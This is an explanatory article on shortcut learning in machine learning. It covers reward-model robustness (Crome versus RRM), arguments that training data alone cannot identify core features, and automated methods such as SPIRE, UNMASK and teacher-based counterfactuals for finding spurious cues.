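Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, although its designers had not written training edits for any of them. This supports the claim that naming core features can protect against some unlisted changes. But many of the changes, such as typing errors, may not have predicted people's preferences in training, so resisting them is not quite the same as ignoring a shortcut. Crome's accuracy still fell by 15 points between RewardBench and reWordBench, compared with 21 points after ordinary training.

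The gains depended on the type of reward model and the task. With Bradley–Terry scores, Crome led RRM by only 2 points overall on RewardBench and scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on difficult conversations. Some of the improvement came from the model that wrote the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini, the Gemma-2-9B-IT reward model scored 85.2 per cent on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench, still better than RRM.

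A practical test is to use the reward model to pick the best of several responses. The more responses there are, the more likely it is that one scores well for a bad reason. Srivastava and colleagues tried this with harmful requests. With the ordinary reward model, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.8 per cent with two responses to 42.1 per cent with 32. With Crome, it still rose, but slightly less, from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent.

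### What happens to a criterion missing from the list

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true quality of an answer depends only on the question and the named criteria. Using this assumption, they prove that in a simplified model with ideal edits, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts, so even many unknown shortcuts add little error. The proof also assumes that changing a core feature never changes a shortcut, but their own example of clarity and length shows that it can.

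If the list omits a criterion that matters, the method can't distinguish it from a shortcut. Suppose a good medical answer should say when to see a doctor, but none of the five criteria includes this. Ideally, both versions in a rewritten pair would contain the warning or both would lack it, so these pairs would not teach the reward model that the warning matters. The ties are a greater danger than the rewritten pairs, which, unlike the incomplete edits in Joshi and He's linear model, don't directly lower the weight on the warning. A property that both answers share cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other.

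Suppose a simple reward model gives each property a fixed weight, whatever the question. If people prefer the answer with the warning 80 per cent of the time when the answers are otherwise alike, the weight on the warning is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An equal number of tied pairs, in which only one answer has the warning, is then added to the data. Each tie counts as half a win for each answer, so the answer with the warning wins 65 per cent of the time overall, and the weight on the warning falls to log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If people had preferred bullet points 80 per cent of the time, their weight would fall by the same amount. The named criteria also lose weight through the ties, but the rewritten pairs restore it.

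A large reward model can take the question into account, so it could learn that the warning doesn't matter in an answer to an unrelated question but does matter in an answer to a medical one. The warning would then keep its value, but so could bullet points. Srivastava and colleagues say these ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. That would leave the shortcut in place for most real uses.

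Srivastava and colleagues also tested ties under the original question. The language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one on the named criteria, keeps the worse answer's style, and labels the two as equally good. This teaches more directly that style doesn't matter, but it does more harm if a criterion is missing. If the better answer has the warning and the rewritten one doesn't, the tie teaches the reward model that the warning is worthless on a question where it matters. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The researchers point to imperfect rewrites as the explanation, but ties under the original question could also be suppressing useful criteria along with shortcuts.

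Adding either kind of tie gave better results than training on the rewritten pairs alone. The best results therefore required both naming the core features and giving the reward model examples of differences it should ignore.

Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs fell by about half a point under Crome, so the method discarded little that predicted preferences in that dataset. This is weak reassurance, because shortcuts also predict those preferences, and a criterion that matters in only a few conversations would barely affect the average. A direct test would remove one of the five criteria before making the edits, then measure how well the reward model still recognised it.

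Naming core features therefore shifts part of the problem from listing shortcuts to listing criteria. The list of criteria is shorter and easier for people to debate, but a reward model may undervalue a criterion that is left out, whereas it may overvalue an omitted shortcut. The language model that writes the criteria can also include a shortcut by mistake. For example, if it treats completeness as a criterion and judges completeness by length, the edits will teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

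## Why training data alone cannot reveal an unnamed shortcut

Every method so far has relied on a person to specify a list of shortcuts, the settings of a simulator or the criteria of a good answer. In general, a program can't work out the core feature from the training data alone, because the same data can come from two worlds in which different features determine the label.

### Two worlds with the same photographs

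Suppose every tank in the training photographs stands in dull light and every truck in sunshine, and the labels are recorded only as 1 and 0. The labeler may have been sorting either vehicles, in which case shape determines the label, or weather, in which case light does.

| Photograph | In the training data? | Label if shape determines it | Label if light determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in dull light | Yes | 1 | 1 |
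| Truck in sunshine | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tank in sunshine | No | 1 | 0 |
| Truck in dull light | No | 0 | 1 |

The training and held-out photographs, and their labels, are the same in both worlds. A training procedure that uses only these data must therefore produce the same model in both or, if it is random, the same models with the same probabilities. Some procedures may favour shape and others light, but none can favour shape in one world and light in the other.

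Randomising the backgrounds doesn't help, because the edited pictures also have the same labels in both worlds.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the core feature depends on the task. Images and labels alone don't specify the task, so they can't rule out the weather sorter, even if it may seem far-fetched.

Alavi gives a short proof that no classifier can exceed 50 per cent accuracy in both worlds on the photographs where shape and light conflict. The two worlds assign opposite labels to these photographs, so a classifier's accuracies in the two worlds always add up to 100 per cent. For example, a model that labels 90 per cent of them correctly in one world labels 10 per cent correctly in the other.

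### When the features sometimes disagree

Real data usually contain a few exceptions to a shortcut, such as a tank photographed in sunshine. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that these exceptions don't always reveal which feature is the shortcut. In its example, the training data are an equal mixture from two environments, such as different hospitals or days, in which the correlations may differ, and nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

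In the vehicle mixture, shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of examples and light in 85 per cent. Both agree in 63.75 per cent, only shape in 11.25 per cent, only light in 21.25 per cent, and neither in 3.75 per cent. Two different worlds produce these same figures. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label, in per cent.

| Core feature | Shape, environment 1 | Shape, environment 2 | Light, environment 1 | Light, environment 2 |
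|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| Light | 80 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Mixing the environments removes the difference between the rows. If the environments are recorded, the core feature can be identified as the one whose agreement with the label stays constant across them.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of this kind, the data fit equally well with another account of how they arose, in which at least one of the original shortcuts is a core feature.

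They also tested the example on coloured images of handwritten digits. In one dataset, shape was the core feature and colour the shortcut, and in the other the roles were reversed. The shortcut agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environments recorded? | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
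| Learning from failures | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every recorded environment. Environment inference estimates the environments from the errors of a model trained in the usual way. Learning from failures gives extra weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong.

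Plain training relied on colour in both datasets because it was the stronger cue, but colour was the shortcut only in the first. Environment inference works if the plainly trained model has learned the shortcut, so it succeeded on the first dataset. On the second, where colour was the core feature, it treated colour as the shortcut and failed. Each method without recorded environments therefore failed on exactly one of the two datasets.

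### What extra information removes the ambiguity

Lin and colleagues' own method doesn't need a full record of the environments. It uses some other recorded variable, such as the time or place of each photograph, and learns to divide the data by it so that unstable correlations become visible. They prove that this identifies the core features under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

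- Once the core features are known, the recorded variable gives no further information about the label.
- For every shortcut, some division of the data by that variable changes the shortcut's link with the label.

They also prove that the method fails if either condition does not hold. A division that can depend freely on the labels breaks the first condition, so guessing the environments from the training data alone doesn't have the same guarantee.

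When the task was to identify land cover from satellite data, with test locations in Africa, plain training scored 58.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues' method scored 66.1 per cent with location as the variable and 62.5 per cent with climate. They attribute the gap between the two to the first condition, because climate is itself evidence of what grows in a place.

In a test on celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiling, and the shortcut was gender. The method had no gender labels but could use other attributes, such as youth and blond hair. With one attribute, it was 47.6 per cent accurate on the hardest test set, the same as plain training. With seven, it reached 67.3 per cent, while invariant risk minimisation with gender labels reached 75.0 per cent. A developer can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut without naming it, but only if some recorded variable is related to it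 in the right way. The proofs cover feature selection and simple linear combinations of features, not the general features that a deep network learns.

### What a complete set of edits guarantees

Edits can also supply the missing information, and Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove what they can achieve at best. Let Z stand for the properties that should not affect the answer, and X(z) for what the input would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

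f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. In other words, no edit to Z ever changes the model's answer.

Suppose the model is later used on data in which the link between Z and the label is different, but the frequency of each label and the process that produces the inputs are the same. Veitch and colleagues prove, under certain conditions on the causal structure, that the invariant model with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant model on the new data. If the label influences the input, as the type of vehicle influences the photograph, the model's expected error doesn't change. Under further conditions, including that each value of Z occurs with more than one label, no other model has a lower worst-case error.

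This guarantee covers every shift in the link between Z and the label, including a complete reversal, but a person decides what Z contains. If Z is only the background, the rule "dull light means tank" satisfies the definition, because changing the background doesn't change the light. The theorem's guarantee then covers new backgrounds but not sunny days. Someone has to add light to Z to exclude the rule, so a set of edits is "complete" only if its designer has already thought of every shortcut.

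The designer may also need to know how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues trained models without edited examples. They used a record of Z and penalized the statistical link between Z and the model's predictions. The right penalty depends on whether the label influences the text or the text influences the label. For example, a product's category influences the text of its reviews, whereas a review's text influences how many readers mark it as helpful. When the task was to predict the category, the penalty suited to labels influenced by the text made the model more sensitive to edits that swapped positive and negative adjectives.

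Alavi offers a guaranteed upper limit on error that a developer can calculate for any trained model. The limit is the error on ordinary held-out data plus the largest share of answers that any one type of edit changes, with allowances for false accepts and sampling error. On the birds with a background and a watermark, the limits were 7.8 to 8.9 per cent, while the measured errors were 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. The limit held in all 20 tests, but it applies only to the types of edit that the developer tried, one at a time. It also assumes that the validator doesn't favour some kinds of picture over others.

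### Equal test scores, different rules

In the table of vehicle photographs, a rule based on shape and a rule based on light both score 100 per cent on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. The paper distinguishes this from cases like the coloured digits, where the shortcut improves the held-out score, so plain training favours it. When several rules score equally well, arbitrary details of training can determine which one the model learns.

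A simple epidemic model shows how the same data can fit two different explanations. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.25 per day both when β = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days, and when β = 0.3 per day and D = 20 days, so early case counts can't distinguish the two cases. Yet in the standard model, about 15 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 53 per cent in the second. Observing how long patients stay infectious would show which case applies, but the early counts don't include that information.

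To look for the same problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

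An experiment on language models directly tested one shortcut, the association of professions with gender. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did the same for other professions. On the ordinary test, the models' judgements had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models that scored almost equally well on the ordinary test therefore relied on gender to very different degrees.

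Later work suggests that the effect depends on scale. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and could identify some runs as outliers. The largest models had only 410 million parameters. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that only the larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training. Even these models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that models trained further on a particular task can also disagree despite similar overall accuracy.

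Models trained from different random seeds can agree without having learned the right rule, because they might all have learned the same shortcut. A related problem arises when coding models receive ambiguous instructions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that for at least half of the ambiguous tasks on one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved the same way.

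### What the argument proves

The two-worlds argument shows that for every training procedure that sees only the tied data, there is a world consistent with those data in which the resulting model is wrong on at least half of the conflicting photographs. Such a procedure therefore can't guarantee a model that handles these photographs well, though the model may still do so in the actual world. Plain training did well on the digits whose core feature was colour, and a model can use some shortcuts safely if the core feature outweighs them. The training data can't confirm that either of these cases applies.

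The two worlds also need not be equally likely. Anyone who knows that the army wants to find tanks will expect shape to matter. But that knowledge comes from outside the photographs, and a training procedure can use it only if someone builds it in.

### Pretraining may favour the right rule

The millions of other pictures used to pretrain a network probably include vehicles in all kinds of light. The network may therefore represent shape and light separately, and may be more likely to use shape than light to learn a new category. This is a serious objection, because pretraining adds information missing from photographs in which shape and light always vary together.

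In Alavi's experiments, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network on suitably edited images raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 66.5 to 95.7 per cent. The same approach reached only 19.0 per cent on the cats and dogs, where the network had learned from scratch. The pretrained network could already recognise birds, but plain training still made it rely on the background and watermark.

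D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images before training on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of these networks disagreed on 25 per cent of images, compared with 51 per cent for pairs of ResNet-50s. On ordinary images of the same classes, the larger networks disagreed on 9 per cent and the ResNet-50s on 25 per cent. Pretraining reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

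The reply assumes that the pretraining data separated the core feature from the shortcut, and that training on it makes the network rely on the core feature. A network can learn from a picture of a tank in sunshine that tanks appear in sunshine, but not whether the new label 1 refers to tanks or to dull weather. If the pretraining pictures also mostly showed tanks among trees, pretraining could even make the network rely more on trees as a shortcut.

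### Several environments may break the tie

The link between light and label may vary across outings while the link between shape and label stays the same. If the developer has photographs from many outings and knows which outing each came from, the methods that use recorded environments can use this difference to favour shape, even if nobody has thought of light as a shortcut.

But dividing the existing photographs by outing doesn't help if shape and light predict the same label in every outing. The developer needs a new outing where they predict different labels. If a cue stays tied to the label in every training environment and changes only in use, the training data can't distinguish it from a core feature. The developer also needs enough environments, because a model trained on only a few cameras can learn to identify each one by its trees, as in the camera-trap example. Wide randomisation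 in a simulator creates many environments easily, but varies only the properties the simulator can change.

### One decisive example

A person could also add one photograph of a tank in sunshine, labeled 1. This contradicts the weather rule, so if the label is correct, the two worlds no longer fit the data equally well.

In a simple linear classifier, one photograph whose light points to the wrong class can be enough to remove the reliance on light. Suppose shape and light are equally strong features, with weights w_s and w_l. The usual photographs then have a margin of w_s + w_l, and the new one has a margin of w_s − w_l. If training makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a fixed overall size, the two weights are equal at first. Adding the new photograph changes the best w_l to 0, so light no longer affects the classification.

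Deep networks may respond less strongly to exceptions than the linear classifier does. A few exceptions changed the behaviour of the game-playing agents but did not stop the network trained on Waterbirds from relying on the background. The reply therefore assumes that the network learns a general rule from the exception instead of memorising it. It also assumes that the exception is labelled correctly, since one false accept can push the linear classifier the other way.

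Finally, someone must supply an example that separates the right features. A person who has never thought about lighting may not look for a photo of a tank in sunshine. Joshi and He's linear model showed that label-flipping edits avoid this difficulty in principle, because the editor needs to know only the core features. Such edits could even correct for the slightly darker film in Minsky's version of the legend.

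## Methods that search for shortcuts nobody listed

Several methods search automatically for shortcuts that nobody has named. Most follow the same loop. A program looks for images that a trained model gets wrong, or for changes to images that alter the model's answers. It proposes a cue that might be responsible, edits some images to change that cue, and checks that the edits kept the true label. If the model depends on the cue, the program retrains the model so that the cue no longer helps, then searches again. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the proposed cues.

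### Hiding one object at a time

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) takes its candidate shortcuts from the objects that annotators had outlined in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its method, SPIRE, hides one kind of object and measures how often this changes the model's prediction about another. In pictures with both a tennis racket and a person, hiding the people changed a small network's prediction about the racket 63 per cent of the time. The same network recognised 86.6 per cent of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2 per cent in photographs without them.

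SPIRE tested all of the roughly 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training images. For 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. A person can then decide which of these patterns are shortcuts.

Correlations in the data would not have revealed all 29 shortcuts. The network relied on people to detect toothbrushes, even though people are no more common in COCO's training pictures with a toothbrush than in the training set as a whole (54 per cent in both). Strong correlations did not always produce shortcuts either. When Plumb and colleagues built training sets with such correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the networks largely ignored the intended shortcut for five of the pairs.

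Hiding an object leaves a grey box, which could become a new shortcut. If SPIRE hid only the people in racket pictures, a grey box would always mean "racket". So it also hides the racket in an equal number of pictures and changes their labels. It adds enough of both kinds of edited picture to make rackets equally common with and without people.

The repair worked less well than the search. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which rewards a model for finding objects without reporting absent ones. It rose only from 46.2 to 47.3 on data where the 29 patterns no longer helped. It rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel, a separate collection of objects in unusual surroundings. SPIRE did much better at telling runways from streets, a task where the network had relied on one dominant shortcut, the presence of aeroplanes. It raised average precision on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2.

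### Writing text cues as code

In *UNMASK*, a language model proposes the cues, because text has no outlined objects to hide. The model reads batches of training examples without their labels and writes each suspected cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One line might check whether a hypothesis contains a negation. *UNMASK* then runs the code on the data and keeps the cues that predict a label in two separate parts of it. On MNLI, it selected ten cues, including versions of word overlap and negation, the two shortcuts researchers already knew well.

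A cue can predict the label without affecting the model, so the next step tests whether the model uses the cue. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue but keep the label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label. If the tested model's probability for the associated label then falls clearly, it was using the cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten.

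In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. The false-accept rate of about 6 per cent matters less here than in ordinary augmentation, because the rewrites are used only to test the model. For retraining, the code marks which original examples contain each cue, and existing methods use those marks to reweight or balance the data.

The best of these retraining methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6. BERT scored about the same with Alavi's rewrites and higher with the method designed specifically for word overlap.

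The search helped more on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as Muslims can become a shortcut. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent without anyone labelling those mentions. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent with human labels. The search found cues for six of the benchmark's eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female".

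### Asking a teacher about altered images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that doesn't require anyone to name the cues. An image generator alters a photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then compares the two versions and decides whether the real class has changed.

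Suppose the generator has to edit a photograph of a tank in dull light so that the model answers "truck". If it adds sunshine, the teacher still sees a tank, and the edited picture joins the training data with the label "tank". If it replaces the tank with a truck, the model's new answer is correct and the picture isn't needed. The teacher has to recognise tanks but doesn't have to know that light was the problem. The generator can make several versions of each photograph, each with a different change, which helps it find more than one shortcut.

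Deciding when to stop is difficult because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so Bender and colleagues choose the model with the highest feedback accuracy. This is the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with four others on nine versions of five datasets. To make the conditions difficult, they used only 800 training images in eight of the nine versions, with just eight images for each rare combination of label and shortcut. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the four combinations, for one version of each dataset. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination. RR-ClArC estimates the direction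 in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises sensitivity to it.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
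| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The teacher-based method came first on six of the nine versions and second on two, even though only the other methods received the true shortcut labels. It failed on the remaining version, a different mixture of the tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

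The comparison favours the teacher-based method in two ways. First, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, so the method had information the others lacked. A human expert could supply similar information, but the experiment doesn't show how reliably people would judge thousands of generated images. Second, DFR usually had just 32 images for retraining, and the network typically already classified them all correctly, so there was little left to correct. Delzer and Bender are among the researchers who developed the teacher-based method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

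### When a search finds a different shortcut

The other methods in the comparison need shortcut labels, which developers don't have for a shortcut they haven't noticed. Delzer and Bender therefore tried to get the labels from spectral relevance analysis, the technique that exposed the watermark on horse pictures. It worked consistently only on the artificial squares. For the smiling task, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it assigned to the strong-watermark group belonged there. For blond hair, it produced no usable groups.

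Automatic clustering almost never gave good labels, so the researchers picked clusters by eye after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

In some of these failures, the analysis may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planned. In the tissue images, it grouped together pictures crossed by a black bar, which in that sample appeared only with healthy tissue. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. The study had no labels for either cue, so it could not test whether they were shortcuts and treated the results as errors. Benchmarks with one known shortcut can therefore penalise a search method for finding another.

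### Describing the model's mistakes

Alavi's procedure collects held-out images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, along with training images that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A vision-language model captions both sets. If phrases such as "bright sunshine" are significantly more common in one set, a language model uses them to form a hypothesis about the context and suggests edits that add or remove the cue.

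The procedure then measures how far each edit shifts the model's preference between the labels. The fair comparison is with a sham edit of the same type, such as replacing one forest with another, because any large edit can shift the model's preference on an image it classifies with low confidence. When Alavi compared against small pixel changes instead, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 sham hypotheses, compared with none when he used sham edits. He switched to sham edits after seeing the results, but the switch didn't alter which edits the procedure finally used.

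Alavi tested the procedure with ready-made edits, which exchange the background or another known cue exactly, and with edits from an image generator. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the best result among the main methods that use group labels. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method, looks for shortcuts in the network's internal representation without naming them. Spawrious is a collection of generated dog pictures in which the background is the shortcut. Ready-made edits don't exist for Spawrious or for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

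| Benchmark | Plain training | Ready-made edits | Generated edits | ShortcutProbe | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8 | – | 42.8 | 82.4 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | – | 73.2 | 55.1 | 80.1 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | – | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44.1 |

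On UrbanCars, where the scene and a nearby object are both shortcuts, the procedure identified the two from the model's mistakes. With ready-made edits it reached 94.1 per cent, higher than any method that used group labels. But someone had already prepared the edits for these shortcuts, and the language model only had to match its hypotheses to them. This result shows that the procedure can choose well from a short list that contains the right answers.

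Generated edits are closer to what a developer would need for an unnamed shortcut. They raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0 to 72.0 per cent, though the result varied from 64.8 to 76.8 across three runs. ShortcutProbe did better on three of the five benchmarks, and the generated edits did better on both versions of Spawrious.

The main weakness was the editing step, because most edits left the type of background unchanged. On CelebA, the procedure correctly identified gender as a possible shortcut but still failed. In one run, the direct gender edit failed the quality check, leaving only an edit to beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edit passed, so the procedure returned the original model.

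Giving the search more freedom didn't solve this problem. Alavi also trained a network to generate the edits that would most affect the classifier, using CLIP to check that the object was still recognisable. The network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP still accepted 79 to 92 per cent of those edits. The resulting classifiers did not outperform plainly trained ones by more than the normal variation between runs.

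### Training predictors that disagree

Developers can train several models that follow different rules and then choose among them, instead of looking for a cue. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, 2022) does this with one network that has several output layers. The layers must all fit the labelled training data but give different answers on unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used.

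In simplified form, training minimises

L = Σᵢ error(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the predictor formed by output layer i, and λ sets the importance of diversity. The first sum uses labelled data. The second uses unlabelled data, and I is the mutual information between two predictors' answers, which is zero if knowing one answer doesn't help to guess the other. Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a predictor that always gave the opposite answer would add nothing new. A further term discourages predictors from giving nearly every image the same label.

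Trained on the vehicle photographs, one predictor might learn to use shape and another to use light. Both fit the training data, but they disagree about an unlabelled photograph of a tank in sunshine. If a person labels that photograph "tank", the developer can discard the predictor that uses light. The person doesn't have to think of light as a shortcut or search for a decisive photograph, because the method selects photographs on which the predictors disagree.

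The unlabelled photographs must include some in which shape and light conflict. If they all come from the original two outings, a predictor that uses shape and one that uses light give identical answers, and the method can't separate them. Even with some conflicts, if light still matches shape in most of the unlabelled photographs, the two predictors' answers remain related, and the penalty pushes training away from these rules even though one is correct. When there are many shortcuts, the two predictors might learn light and background, and neither would use shape.

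*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Harold Benoit and colleagues, 2023) found that diversification methods are very sensitive to the mixture of unlabelled data. It also found that diversity alone was not enough for out-of-distribution generalization, and that the results depended heavily on the network's design and pretraining.

Disagreement between networks can also guide a search for named cues. Alavi tried a version of his procedure that used no labels on the held-out images. It relied on images on which the model was unsure or on which two plainly trained networks disagreed. This version confirmed the same ready-made edits in all nine runs. The two networks, however, differed only in their random seeds, so a shortcut that both had learned might have caused no disagreement.

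### Held-out data without exceptions

A search that starts from mistakes needs images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many of a model's errors are useful in this sense. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the images, and the model departs from the shortcut in a small fraction ε of cases. The share of errors that come from exceptions to the shortcut is

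(1 − ε)(1 − p) / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 5 per cent of the images but 72 per cent of the errors, so the captions of the misclassified images would hint strongly at the shortcut. The exceptions' share of the errors falls to 33 per cent at p = 0.99 and about 5 per cent at p = 0.999. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, none of the errors are exceptions. The misclassified images might then show tanks behind branches, but they would not point to the light.

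Garg and colleagues use errors to sort the training examples into easy and hard branches of a tree-shaped classifier. On Waterbirds, 82 per cent of the landbirds on water ended up in hard branches. This confirms that errors can reveal a shortcut when the data contain exceptions.

Even when the training set contains exceptions to a shortcut, a network may have memorised them. In seven of the nine versions Delzer and Bender tested, the uncorrected network classified every training image correctly, so its mistakes appeared only on new images. Most of their validation sets had two images of each rare combination, far too few to compare captions reliably.

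SPIRE and the teacher-based method alter images and check whether the model's answer changes, so they don't depend on the model making mistakes. Delzer and Bender report that an earlier version of the teacher-based method worked even when the shortcut and the label always agreed. This is consistent with the proof that training data alone can't determine which feature is core, because the teacher supplies the missing information.

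### Cues outside the vocabulary

Each search can propose only certain kinds of cue. SPIRE, in its main form, tests the objects that COCO's annotators outlined, which don't include sunlight or watermarks. *UNMASK* can propose only cues that fit into a line of code, so it can't find shortcuts in topic or style. When its first stages searched one part of a human preference dataset, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. As *UNMASK* acknowledges, this could mean that the data contained no superficial cues, or that the code couldn't express them.

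Alavi's procedure depends on what a captioning model describes, and by design it drops properties of the object itself. It might propose "overcast sky" for the tanks, but it would probably miss the soft shading on their metal. It would probably also miss the slightly darker film in Minsky's version of the legend, because captions rarely describe such small differences. The generator in the teacher-based method is not limited to words and could darken the picture, but the method is designed to produce changes that a person can notice, so that the teacher can judge them.

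### Shortcuts that hide one another

A search can also miss a cue that it has proposed and edited correctly. In the earlier linear example, any two of the three cues outweigh the third. Replacing the forest with gravel in a normal photograph of a tank leaves the answer "tank", and so does replacing the dull light with sunshine. The answer changes to "truck" only when both cues change, so a test that changes one cue at a time and looks for a different answer finds nothing.

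When the build is clearly visible, replacing the background changes the answer only in the 5 per cent of photographs where the light is already unusual. SPIRE's threshold is 40 per cent, so it would miss this shortcut. Measuring the change in the total of the weights works better, because each edit lowers the total by 5.89 even when the answer stays the same.

Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. A test that checked whether editing one shortcut changed the model's answer found none in three of five runs, because the other seven were enough to keep the answer the same. A test that measured the model's margin found all eight, which was possible because he had prepared an exact edit for each. Training on the corresponding edits then gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.2 per cent, about as good as when he chose the edits himself.
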